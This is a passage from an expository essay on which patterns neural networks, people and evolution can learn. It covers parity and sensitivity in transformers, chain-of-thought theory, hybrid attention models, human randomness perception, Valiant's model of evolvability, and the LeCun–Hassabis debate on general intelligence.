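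$$\text{average squared change in output} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n} - \text{a small term},$$

where the change comes from moving the parameters a tiny distance in a random direction. For parity the right-hand side is close to 1, on a scale where reversing every answer would give 4. However small the movement, it has this effect once the input is long enough. For the other two functions, the right-hand side shrinks to zero or below as the input grows.

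Training therefore has to find parameters within a very small region, and a solution that works for short strings tends to fail on longer ones. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on longer and longer strings, the loss around the solution became steeper for parity but not for the majority function.

Recurrent networks, an older type, don't have this trouble. They read one symbol at a time and update a memory of fixed size. For parity, they need to remember only one bit, which they flip whenever they read a 1. Hahn and Rofin cite experiments in which recurrent networks learned this easily and applied it to longer strings. So the weakness is specific to transformers that have to answer immediately, and the theorem no longer applies if they can write out intermediate steps.

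Few everyday judgements depend on every detail. Changing one word of a restaurant review, for example, seldom turns it from favourable to unfavourable. But some exact tasks do depend on every detail. The check digit at the end of a credit card number, which is there to catch typing errors, changes whenever any other single digit does. A learner biased toward low sensitivity would do well on the reviews and badly on the check digits.

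### Languages that no human speaks

Human languages also avoid certain patterns, and networks may or may not find the same ones difficult. Noam Chomsky and others have claimed that studying language models reveals nothing about human language because the models would learn an impossible language as easily as a real one. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2-sized networks on about 100 million words of English and on altered versions of that text.

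Some versions reordered each sentence by a fixed rule, such as reversing it or shuffling it in a way that depended only on its length. Another version replaced the ending that shows whether a verb is singular or plural with a marker placed four words later. Linguists know of no human language whose grammar depends on counting words like this.

The networks learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. Anyone who knows the rule behind a fixed shuffle can undo it, so the shuffled text has exactly the same Shannon entropy as the original, and any extra loss must come from the learner. The difference was small for the misplaced marker, but the networks still learned the marker better when it came directly after the verb.

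Tim Hunter objected that this last comparison doesn't isolate counting. Kallini and colleagues compared a rule that puts the marker four words after the verb with one that puts it right beside the verb, so their networks may have had trouble with the distance rather than the counting. Human grammars refer to phrases, so a fair comparison would use a rule such as "at the end of the next phrase", which also puts the marker some distance from the verb.

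Attempts to extend the result to other languages have reached different conclusions. In 2025, Xiulin Yang and colleagues trained networks on 12 languages and found that GPT-2 largely distinguished each real language from its impossible counterparts. But some impossible versions of one language were easier to learn than other real languages. Later that year, Imry Ziv and colleagues applied the same method to a wider set of languages and alterations. In most cases GPT-2 learned the real and impossible versions equally easily, and they found no systematic separation between the two groups.

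Much of this evidence could be explained more narrowly by a bias towards local patterns. Taiga Someya and colleagues reported in 2025 that both transformers and recurrent networks have more trouble with a language when the few preceding symbols are less useful for predicting the next one. Reversing a sentence keeps neighbouring words together, whereas shuffling it thoroughly scatters them. If this is the main bias, networks share it with people, but they don't rule out everything that human grammars do. Difficulty with thoroughly shuffled sentences doesn't make a language model worse in practice, because nobody writes them.

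### Looking things up in earlier text

Whole families of networks handle one pattern in ordinary text badly. If an article introduces a scientist called Dr Okafor, a reader who later sees "Dr" can guess the name that follows. Researchers call this associative recall. Transformers do it with attention, which compares the current position with every earlier one. The computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length, so researchers have designed many alternatives that need less.

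In 2023, Simran Arora and colleagues examined some of these alternatives by training 17 models, some with attention and others with gated convolutions, which combine earlier words in largely fixed patterns. The best gated-convolution models had a perplexity up to 2.1 points higher than the attention models. Of this gap, 82% came from tokens that a model could predict by recalling a pair of tokens from earlier in the same text, though these were only about 6% of all tokens. On them, an attention model with 70 million parameters did better than a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion.

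If 6% of tokens account for 82% of a gap, the average gap on those tokens is about 70 times as large as on the rest. The models that use less compute did almost as well as transformers on the rest of the text, and their overall score barely reflected how badly they did at recall.

Recurrent networks learn parity easily but are weak at recalling items from a long list, because their memory has a fixed size. Samy Jelassi and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 by giving models a phone book and asking for one person's number. A list of 1,000 seven-digit numbers contains about 23,000 bits, even without the names. Because the question comes after the list, the network can't safely drop any entry while reading, and a long enough list will overflow any fixed memory. A transformer keeps the whole list and searches it when the question comes.

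Most developers have responded by combining the two designs. Arora and colleagues found that adding a limited form of attention to their convolutions closed 97.4% of the gap. Later, larger hybrids consist mostly of layers that need less computation than full attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both from 2025, have three such layers for every layer of full attention, and IBM's Granite 4.0 has nine. Alibaba kept a hybrid design for Qwen3.5 in 2026. Because only a quarter of its layers use full attention, Kimi Linear needs up to 75% less memory for earlier text, and Moonshot reported that it outperformed a comparable model with full attention in every layer.

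MiniMax, another Chinese developer, released a hybrid in January 2025 that used full attention in one layer out of eight and seemed as good as an ordinary transformer on standard tests. But the company went back to full attention for its M2 model that October, saying that at larger scale the hybrid had shown clear weaknesses on problems that require several linked steps of reasoning.

Such problems magnify small failures of recall. If a problem needs eight facts from earlier in the text, and a model retrieves each one correctly 95% of the time, it will retrieve all eight only 66% of the time. At 99% per fact, it will retrieve all eight 92% of the time. These two models would differ by only four points on a test that asks for one fact at a time, and their average log loss might be almost the same.

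## How a restricted learner gains range by working in steps

A learner that can find only simple patterns may still manage complicated tasks if it works in steps. Few people can multiply two four-digit numbers at a glance, but anyone who knows the times tables and can add small numbers can do it with pencil and paper. Language models do something similar when they write a chain of thought.

This is the main argument that a learner could ignore most kinds of pattern and still be generally intelligent. It has four premises:

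1. Any task that a computer can do in a reasonable time breaks down into small operations, each of which uses only a few inputs.
2. Each small operation is a simple pattern that a restricted learner can learn.
3. The learner can write down each result and read it again later, so it can apply the operations one after another.
4. The learner has examples of the steps or can discover them by itself.

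Theorists have proved versions of the first three premises. Whether a learner can get hold of the right steps is much less certain.

### The secret parity in 19 steps

The last bit of each 100-bit block is the parity of 20 of the 50 flips, a secret set that methods relying on averages can't find in a single step. Suppose every block also comes with a worked solution. It starts with the parity of the first two flips in the set, combines that result with the third flip, and continues until the 19th result, which is the block's last bit. Each step applies the same rule, giving 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match.

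The learner still has to find which two bits each step combines. Leaving aside the copied bits, there are 1,225 possible pairs at the first step and 2,278 at the last, because by then the learner can also use the 18 results already written. Over all 19 steps it has to test about 33,000 pairs, compared with 47 trillion possible sets. The right pair always gives the written result and a wrong pair gives it half the time, so about 30 blocks are enough to tell them apart.

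The steps also make the larger version easy. When the secret set contains 200 of the 500 flips, the learner has to test about 36 million pairs instead of more than 10¹⁴⁴ sets. Even if 10% of the written results were wrong at random, the right pair would still match at least 82% of the time. Nobody knows an efficient way to learn noisy parities of this size from the last bit alone.

Partial knowledge of the secret set is also useful now, because each pair the learner finds immediately improves its prediction of one written bit.

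### Breaking a computation into small operations

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function of *d* inputs "compositionally sparse" if it is a composition of simpler functions that each depend on only a few variables, and the number of these simpler functions grows no faster than some fixed power of *d*. They prove that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time has this property.

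The proof starts from a Turing machine, which reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. Writing out the whole tape after every step, one row below another, gives a grid in which each entry depends only on a few nearby entries in the row above, much as in a cellular automaton. If the machine runs for polynomial time, the grid has polynomial size. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), which lists the language model GPT-5 as its second author, turns the grid into a circuit whose gates have at most three inputs, then replaces each gate with a small piece of neural network.

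Deep networks can be much smaller than shallow ones when the function they approximate is compositionally sparse. To approximate such a function of *d* inputs to within ε, a network with one hidden layer may need around ε⁻ᵈ parameters, while a deep network whose layers follow the function's decomposition needs around *d*ε⁻². With eight inputs and an accuracy of 0.1, the shallow network may need around 100 million parameters and the deep one around 800, ignoring constant factors.

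Poggio's example is the product of eight numbers. A deep network can multiply them in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. He argues that a shallow network would need exponentially many units. But that advantage depends on the inputs. If the numbers are all +1 or −1, their product is a parity, and a single layer of eight threshold gates can count the −1s, which is enough to determine the product. An earlier review, *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016), points out that splitting addition across layers gains nothing.

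The theorem covers so many functions that we can't use it to identify which ones are learnable. A decryption rule with its key and rule 30 run for 48 steps are both compositionally sparse. The 2016 review conceded that it was unclear why practical problems should break down in a convenient way. The newer theorem guarantees that every efficiently computable function breaks down somehow, but the result may be a long list of elementary machine operations that no learner would find. A function can also have many decompositions, and Danhofer and colleagues leave open which one a network would learn.

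### How much power the steps add

A transformer that answers immediately passes its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. This limits it to TC⁰, the class of functions that threshold circuits of fixed depth can compute. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that each token the transformer writes allows another round of computation, so *T* tokens allow about *T* operations in sequence.

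*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of steps it writes for an input of length *n*.

| Number of steps | What a transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which probably leaves out some finite automata |
| Proportional to log *n* | At most what a computer can decide with working memory proportional to log *n* |
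| Proportional to *n* | Everything a finite automaton can decide, and possibly more |
| Proportional to *n*² | Also whether one-way links connect one point in a network to another |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

They know of no specific problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps. The "probably" in the table reflects standard but unproved conjectures in complexity theory.

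The positive results assume that attention can focus entirely on one earlier position or spread evenly over several, and that no position attends to itself. They also require a slightly generalised form of the normalisation used in real transformers, and numbers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Under these assumptions, some setting of the parameters performs the required computation, but training may not find it, just as training struggles to find the setting that computes parity.

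*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of steps. This is the standard of generality Hassabis appeals to. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) give a simple construction. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To take the next step, the network adds up the moves to find the machine's position on the tape. It then finds the most recent token that records a write at that position, copies the symbol, and looks up what to do next in a small table.

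The written text therefore serves as the learner's memory, and the learner must be able to look things up in it. As Joshi and colleagues point out, a predictor that sees only the last *d* bits can't carry out a computation that needs more than *d* bits of memory, however many steps it takes. A learner that didn't learn to recall earlier text would do fairly well on average, as the gated-convolution models did, but it would lose much of the range that working in steps provides.

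### Learning when someone supplies the steps

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proves that even a linear predictor can learn any efficiently computable function from suitable worked examples. Such a predictor is a single threshold gate, which can't compute the parity of two bits *a* and *b* directly. But if it first writes down *c*, which is 1 only when both bits are 1, then

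$$a \oplus b = a + b - 2c ,$$

and it can calculate the parity at the next step. Since a circuit of threshold gates can compute any efficiently computable function, the learner can write out the value of one gate at a time.

The theorem assumes that the training data include every gate's value and that some linear rule fits each step exactly. It also uses a separate predictor for each step. To keep the chance of any error in *T* steps below ε, Malach requires each predictor to have an error rate below ε/*T*, so longer chains need more examples.

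Malach also trained an attention-free network with 775 million parameters to multiply four-digit numbers by writing out the working. It got 96.9% of unseen problems exactly right, compared with a reported 5.3% for GPT-4, a leading general-purpose model at the time. The training data came from three-quarters of all possible pairs of numbers, so the test shows that the network could multiply new pairs of four-digit numbers, but not that it could multiply longer ones. In another experiment, a linear model trained on children's stories often wrote grammatical text, though its stories were worse than those of small transformers.

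Kim and Suzuki (2024) prove in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that gradient descent can learn which inputs to combine at each step of a parity calculation. The calculation combines *k* secret bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until one bit remains, which takes *k* − 1 steps. During training, the network receives the correct earlier results at every step instead of its own, a method called teacher forcing. Trained this way on somewhat more than *d*² examples of *d* bits each, a one-layer transformer learns the parity in a single update.

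The single update works because the right pair of inputs agrees with the written result in every example, while the agreements for other pairs average out. But the network's designers fixed the tree of pairs in advance, required *k* to be a power of two, and built in a function that computes the parity of two bits, so the network only has to learn which two inputs each step uses.

Kim and Suzuki also trained networks to find the parity of 32 bits out of 64. Networks whose intermediate results weren't scored never did better than guessing. When the intermediate results were scored but each network had to build on its own earlier ones, it improved at some steps but never at the final answer. Networks did learn the task with teacher forcing, which lets them build on the true earlier results during training. They also learned it when later steps were blocked until the earlier ones were reliable,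 though scoring still required the true intermediate results. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives an upper bound on the error for the parity of a whole string. The bound grows linearly with the string's length if the training data include intermediate steps, and exponentially if they don't.

Joshi and colleagues replace Malach's separate predictors with a single rule that the learner applies at each of *T* steps, as a language model does. They measure how rich a class of rules is by its VC dimension *D*, the largest number of inputs to which the rules can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. The number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to *D* log *T* when the examples include the worked steps, but can grow in proportion to *DT* when they include only the answers. If *D* is 100 and *T* is 1,000, these are roughly 1,000 and 100,000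 examples, ignoring constant factors.

Some classes can be learned without more data as the chains get longer. A Turing machine with ten states and three symbols has a table of 30 entries, each with 60 possible values. About 13,000 examples are enough to learn such a machine to within 1% error with 99% confidence, by the earlier formula for a finite set of hypotheses, whether the machine runs for a hundred steps or a billion. If the examples include the steps, the learner only has to copy the entries it sees into its table.

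These guarantees assume that one rule in the class generates all the data, that chains have a fixed length, and that new problems resemble the training problems. They don't cover chains longer than those in training. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) and *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) study how much data long chains require under a stricter standard, where one wrong token makes the whole chain wrong.

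### When nobody supplies the steps

Joshi and colleagues also show that a learner may need to see the steps to learn efficiently. They take a single threshold gate that reads the last *d* bits and apply it repeatedly. A learner that sees every step can find the gate's weights efficiently by linear programming. Under the kind of cryptographic assumptions that Kearns and Valiant used, they prove that no efficient method exists for a learner that sees only the final answers.

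Ciphers therefore remain secure against learners that work in steps. Decryption is a series of small operations, and a transformer with the key could write them out one by one. But an eavesdropper sees only the encrypted messages and perhaps some of the originals. People who want to keep a secret don't publish the intermediate results, which would often help her find the key, just as the first written result in the parity example reveals two members of the secret set.

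Measurements of nature also usually omit the intermediate steps. A weather station records the pressure and the rain, but not everything that happened in the air between the two. Text is a better source because textbooks, proofs and computer programs often spell out their steps. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that this may explain how language models learn to reason.

The steps don't have to appear in the same text. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its internal activity represented Texas before it produced the answer, Austin. Many texts mention that Dallas is in Texas, and many others mention that Austin is its capital, so a model can learn each fact separately and then combine them. A model can't learn a step this way if the step's result never appears in any text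 and doesn't improve any prediction by itself. Danhofer and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training can discover steps in general.

### Learning the steps by trial and error

A learner can also try different steps and keep those that lead to correct answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model called R1-Zero this way, rewarding it for correct final answers and a standard format. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions at this stage. During training, its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its chains of thought grew longer.

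But R1-Zero had already learned from a huge amount of text, including many worked solutions. Later in 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared several models before and after similar training. The trained models solved more problems when they had one attempt at each, but with enough attempts the original models solved at least as many. This suggests that the training mostly made the models use steps they could already produce.

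Trial and error can teach a model to work in steps even when worked steps are rare in the original data. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies a model that first trains on parity problems, some with steps and some with only the answer, and then receives rewards. Suppose such a model writes out the steps in 1% of its attempts and always gets those right. In the rest it guesses, and is right half the time. If we train the model to imitate only its correct attempts, the odds that it writes out the steps double each round. After ten rounds, it does so about 91% of the time. This works only if the model sometimes writes out the steps to begin with.

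The problems must also include some easy ones. If a model picks the right step half the time, it completes a two-step problem once in four attempts but a 20-step problem only once in about a million. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a very simple transformer that must follow links through a network and gets rewards only for correct final answers. If enough of the problems need few steps, the transformer learns a general method that also works on longer chains. As the share of such problems approaches zero, learning becomes infeasible. The paper reports that experiments with language models on mathematics support this result.

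Rewarding final answers doesn't avoid the cryptographic limits. Anyone who has the correct answers can work out the rewards, so an efficient trial-and-error method would also be an efficient way to learn from answers alone. Joshi and colleagues' theorem shows that some rules can't be learned efficiently from answers alone, if the cryptographic assumptions hold. Trial and error works when the learner can build on short problems or partly correct attempts.

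### The cost in time and accumulated errors

Working in steps takes longer than answering immediately. A learner can take fewer, larger steps, but each one is then harder to learn. Malach proves a trade-off of this kind for parities, and the secret parity gives a sense of its size:

| Most bits combined in one step | Steps needed | Possible choices at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 1,225 |
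| 5 | 5 | 2.1 million |
| 10 | 3 | 10 billion |
| 20 | 1 | 47 trillion |

Working in steps may not help at all if the steps are too large, as with the networks that wrote out too few intermediate rows of rule 54. Making the steps small enough to learn may require so many of them that the whole computation takes too long. Merrill and Sabharwal note that even a polynomial number of steps can be impractical for a large transformer, since each step means running the whole network again.

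Errors also accumulate. If a model takes each step correctly with a probability of 99%, and one mistake ruins the answer, its chance of completing 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37 .$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. The two models' log loss differs by only about 0.013 bits per step, less than a quarter of what O'Connor and Andreas's language model gained from distant text. A learner that drops patterns that improve its predictions by only a hundredth of a bit per token may therefore predict almost as well as before but fail most long tasks.

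Small errors can also grow when the intermediate results are continuous quantities. If each stage of a calculation can double the error it receives, Poggio's bound on the error after 20 stages is about 10 million times the error of a single stage. Writing each result as a definite symbol prevents this growth as long as the symbol is correct, because a value of 0.98 becomes exactly 1 before the next step begins.

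Checking can reduce such mistakes. If the 99% model does every step three times and keeps the majority answer, its chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 97%, using three times the computation. This assumes its mistakes are independent, but a model that has learned a step wrongly will probably make the same mistake all three times.

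## Evidence from human and animal minds

People are the usual example of a learner that is limited but still general. A human brain has a fixed number of cells and a few decades to learn, yet it can learn chemistry, chess and foreign languages. This example supports the case for restricted learners only if people miss large classes of patterns and what they can still do counts as general intelligence.

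### What people notice

Eight heads in a row look less random than HHTHTTTH, although a fair coin produces each sequence with a probability of one in 256. The psychologists Tom Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum explained this in a series of studies that began in 2001. They propose that people judge how strongly a sequence *x* points to a random source instead of a regular one:

$$\text{randomness}(x) = \log_2 \frac{P(x \mid \text{random})}{P(x \mid \text{regular})} .$$

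Suppose a regular source is equally likely to be one that repeats the last flip 90% of the time or one that switches 90% of the time. Eight heads then score about −4.9 bits, which looks regular, and the mixed sequence scores about 4.4 bits, which looks random.

The score depends on which regular sources a person considers. If they included every computer program, weighted by length, the score would be roughly the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity minus its length. Griffiths, Tenenbaum and two colleagues argued in 2018 that this is too general to describe people, because it counts regularities that nobody recognises. For example, a short program can print the binary digits of π, but the digits look like coin flips to anyone who hasn't been told what they are. Models that allow only simple sources, such as ones that repeat a short motif or mirror the first half of a sequence, fit people's judgements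 much better. In 2003 Griffiths and Tenenbaum found that the regularities people detect depend on whether they see the sequence all at once or one flip at a time. That makes sense if memory is part of the limit, since a mirror image is hard to spot without remembering the first half.

People also see regularities that aren't there. Ruma Falk and Clifford Konold reported in 1997 that sequences of coin flips look most random when about 60% of neighbouring flips differ. A fair coin averages 50%, so its ordinary streaks look suspicious.

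Other animals have different limits. In 2021 Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues showed people and baboons six four-sided shapes at a time. Five were the same apart from size and rotation, and the sixth had one corner moved, always by the same distance. The base shapes ranged from squares to irregular figures with no equal sides, parallel sides or right angles. People found the odd one out much more easily when the shapes were regular. French kindergarten children and Himba adults in Namibia with no formal schooling showed the same effect. The baboons learned the task but did no better with squares than with irregular shapes, even after extensive training.

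A convolutional network trained to recognise objects predicted the baboons' errors. To predict the human errors, the researchers needed a model that listed exact properties such as right angles and parallel sides. They suggest that people encode shapes in something like a symbolic language, and that this may be special to humans. Declan Campbell and colleagues cast doubt on the first suggestion in 2024, when they reported that large pre-trained networks come closer to the human pattern without built-in symbols. Whatever the explanation, both species saw squares, and only the humans benefited from their being square.

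People also leave out details they could easily see. Mark Ho and colleagues (2022) had people steer a dot through small mazes full of obstacles, then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle and tested their memory of where it was. The researchers' model scores each simplified version *c* of a maze by

$$\text{value}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c| ,$$

where *U*(π_*c*) is how well a plan made with the simplified version works in the real maze, and |*c*| is the number of obstacles it includes. A maze with seven obstacles has 128 simplified versions. People were more aware of the obstacles that the best-scoring versions kept, and remembered them better. Distance from the route doesn't explain this, since some mazes had an important obstacle far from the best path and people tended to remember it.

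Ignoring details that don't affect the current plan is consistent with value equivalence, and it lasts only as long as the plan. Someone who ignored a wall on the way to one goal can take account of it on the way to the next. The geometry experiment found a more persistent limit in the baboons. The randomness studies fall somewhere between these cases, because they measure what people notice at a glance in short sequences. The same people might find many more patterns if they had pencil and paper, a few hours and a reason to look.

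### What evolution can find

The process that built human brains is itself a limited learner, at least in the model of evolution that Leslie Valiant published in 2009. It works as follows:

1. Every situation has an ideal response, such as fleeing or staying put.
2. A genome encodes a rule for responding. Its fitness is how well its responses agree with the ideal ones, averaged over the situations that arise.
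3. In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants.
4. If some variants are noticeably fitter, one of them takes over. If none is, a variant of about the same fitness does.

A class of rules is evolvable if some mutation scheme gets close to any ideal rule in the class with a polynomial population size and number of generations. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) describes this model of evolution as a constrained form of PAC learning, Valiant's earlier and now standard model of learning from random examples.

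Vitaly Feldman showed in 2008 how severe the constraint is by proving that a class is evolvable exactly when it can be learned with correlational statistical queries. An ordinary statistical query can return any average over the data, but a correlational one, as *Classification Under Misspecification* (2020) defines it, can return only how well a proposed response agrees with the correct one on average. Survival gives about this much feedback, since it reflects how well a lineage does overall but doesn't show which of its responses were wrong.

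Parities cannot be learned even with the stronger kind of query, so they are not evolvable, as *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) explains. To see why, suppose an animal can sense five cues, each present half the time and independent of the others. In one world it should flee when most of the cues are present, and in another when an odd number are. The table gives the share of correct responses for an animal that applies each world's rule to only some of the cues.

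| Cues the animal uses | Flee when most are present | Flee when the number is odd |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 50% |
| 3 | 81% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

In the first world, each step toward the ideal rule helps. In the second, a rule that uses fewer than all five cues does no better than a coin flip, so selection can't favor partial rules, and the whole rule has to arise by chance mutation. With five cues that would soon happen. Even for a parity of 20 flips out of 50, the roughly 10³⁰ bacteria on Earth could easily try all 47 trillion possible sets by blind search. But a parity of 200 flips out of 500 has more than 10¹⁴⁴ possible sets, far too many for them to try.

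People can nevertheless find such a parity in noise-free data by writing down equations and solving them. Evolution has therefore produced a learner that can discover parities, although it can't discover them itself. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits only the rules that selection can put into the genome, because nobody's genome contains the parity. Evolution had to produce a brain that remembers individual events, compares them and follows instructions, and a slightly better memory is useful long before it is good enough for algebra. The brain then works with single examples, which are not available to selection. This account is plausible but unproven, because nobody has shown that the abilities behind human reasoning are evolvable in Valiant's sense.

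### How well the model fits biology

One half of Feldman's equivalence, that every class learnable by these queries is evolvable, deserves less trust than the other as a claim about biology. To prove it, Feldman constructs an evolutionary algorithm that simulates the queries, as *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains. The construction can use any efficiently computable scheme of mutation, including schemes designed so that the surviving variant reveals the answer to a query. Mutation in real DNA isn't designed this way, so this half probably overstates what biological evolution can do.

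The negative result holds up better. For example, Valiant's basic model leaves out sexual reproduction. Varun Kanade showed in 2011 that adding recombination can greatly reduce the number of generations needed for some classes, though it requires a larger population. But mixing two genomes that each have part of a parity doesn't help selection favour either part.

A parity could still evolve in an environment that changes. The model judges every generation by the same ideal rule, but in a real environment an animal may first benefit from a simpler rule that later becomes part of a harder one. In 2003, Richard Lenski and colleagues tested something like this with self-copying computer programs that mutated and competed for processing time. The hardest task they rewarded was to report which bits of two numbers were equal, which at each position is the reverse of a two-bit parity. This task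 evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler logical tasks also earned rewards, and in none of 50 when it was the only task rewarded. A two-bit parity poses no statistical difficulty, and the obstacle here was the number of instructions that had to come together. Even so, the result matches what Abbe and colleagues found for gradient descent, where intermediate terms make a large parity much easier to learn.

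Organisms in the model learn nothing during their lives and pass on only genes, which is the biggest difference between the model and biology. People learn most of what they know about parities, or anything else taught in schools, from other people. So although humans are the product of a restricted learner, we can't infer much from that about which patterns they can learn.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

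In December 2025, a public dispute began over whether human intelligence is general at all. In *EP20* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck published on 15 December, LeCun said that general intelligence does not exist. The Decoder quotes him as calling our sense of our own generality "simply an illusion". One of his examples was chess, which he thinks people play badly because they lack the memory to search many lines of play.

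Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from. But he argued that the brain's architecture is approximately a Turing machine, so it can in principle learn anything computable. In response to the chess example, he said that Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, but brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, modern science and the Boeing 747.

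LeCun answered with a count. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the brain receives one of 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, and recognising something means giving a yes or no to each of them. The number of ways to do that is

$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}} .$$

He then supposed that the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and that 32 bits describe each one. The whole brain takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits to specify, so it can represent at most

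$$2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}$$

functions. The exponent in the first number has more than 300,000 digits, and the exponent in the second has 16. LeCun concluded that people are not just specialised but ridiculously so.

LeCun had made the argument before, in the AI Podcast interview clip *Yann LeCun*, where he pairs it with a thought experiment about a device that scrambles the fibres of a baby's optic nerve in a fixed but random way. All the information still arrives, but points that are neighbours in the world end up far apart in the visual cortex, where neurons connect mostly to those nearby. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. He adds that we feel general because we can't imagine the tasks we are missing. For example, physicists call the unknown motions of a gas's molecules heat, but he suggests that those motions may have a strong structure that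 we aren't wired to perceive.

### What the count proves

The arithmetic is correct, but a limit of this kind applies to any finite machine. A machine that stores *B* bits can represent at most 2ᴮ functions, so it can represent every yes-or-no function of *n* bits only if 2ⁿ is no more than *B*. On LeCun's figures, the brain's limit is 51 bits. Lin and colleagues calculate that even a machine with one bit for every atom in the universe would be limited to about 260 bits. The count therefore refutes the idea that people are universal, but it would refute it for any other mind too, so it can't show that humans are unusually specialised.

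The count also treats all functions as equally important, as the no-free-lunch theorems do, even though nearly all of them assign answers as if by coin flips. Someone who saw ten different images a second for 80 years would see about 25 billion. A yes-or-no question about each of those images has 2^25,000,000,000 possible sets of answers, and the brain's 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits could store any one set more than 100,000 times over. A brain therefore has enough capacity to hold the right answers, whatever they are, for everything its owner will ever see. People are limited by which answers they can give to images they haven't seen before, which the count doesn't measure.

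*General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025), a blog post replying to LeCun, similarly argues that his denial of general intelligence works only because he has quietly expanded the tasks in question to all possible problems in all possible universes. The post uses "universality" for competence at all of those problems. It defines generality as the capacity to become competent in new domains through learning and abstraction, and holds that humans plainly have this capacity.

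LeCun's answer to this in the interview is that a list of the domains people have mastered can contain only domains people could master, so we can't tell from its length what is missing. This seems to me the better part of his case, and the scrambled nerve illustrates it better than the count does. Describing the scrambling takes about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes, roughly the size of a photograph on a phone. A visual system's failure to cope with that is much better evidence of its limits than a failure to represent a typical function of a million bits.

 

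But the example also shows how people can overcome such limits. In 2007 Nicolas Le Roux and colleagues scrambled the pixels of natural images in the same way each time and used a program to work out where they belonged. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so the program could recover the approximate positions of about a thousand pixels from about a thousand images. Engineers could use the same idea to build a second device for the child's optic nerve that undoes the effect of the first. The child would then be able to see, even though the visual cortex would be as restricted as before.

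For decades, biologists tried to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, with only partial success until DeepMind's AlphaFold. Unaided human minds had missed a real and important pattern, but people built the program that found it. Whether this counts for or against human generality depends on whether tools count as part of the people who made them.

### Time and memory that nobody has

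The Turing-machine standard in Hassabis's reply is too easy to meet. Almost any system that can follow rules and keep notes meets it, whereas no finite mind could meet the standard set by LeCun's count. LeCun conceded in the same exchange that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could compute anything computable, but he objected that this would be hopelessly inefficient for most problems. He called the disagreement largely one of vocabulary.

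Chess illustrates the inefficiency. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined around 200 million positions a second. A person examining one position a minute by hand would need about 380 years to match each second of that work. Such a person can play like Deep Blue "given enough time", but a game would take far longer than a human lifetime.

The reply is right that people have something baboons apparently lack. People can write down a procedure, teach it to others and build a machine to run it, so the range of problems they can solve keeps growing while their brains stay the same. But that is an observation about history, and the Turing-machine argument adds little to it, because a learner that can run any program still needs a practical way to find the right one.

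In a February 2026 paper, Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they confuse the two kinds of intelligence, and say that people have neither. They concede less than LeCun did on X, calling it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately Turing-complete. They argue that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that beats him. But people write those programs, so the example also supports the view that human intelligence is general.

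### Adaptability as a substitute for generality

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to pursue what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence instead of general intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also to do useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialisation partly from limited resources. If a learner divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. But shopkeepers and astronomers use the same arithmetic, so not every task needs separate learning, and the argument is not decisive. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but they point out that it can hurt when the tasks compete for the same capacity.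 They doubt that one system will ever be the best at both folding proteins and folding laundry.

Goldfeder and colleagues may well be right about the best possible performance, but broad competence doesn't require it. A family doctor is useful without matching a specialist in every field, if she knows when to refer a patient. They also suggest combining specialists into larger systems where necessary, and describe the brain as "a system of systems". Such a system could be broadly competent even though each of its parts ignores most patterns. It would still need some way to recognise which part can handle a new problem, and when none of them can.

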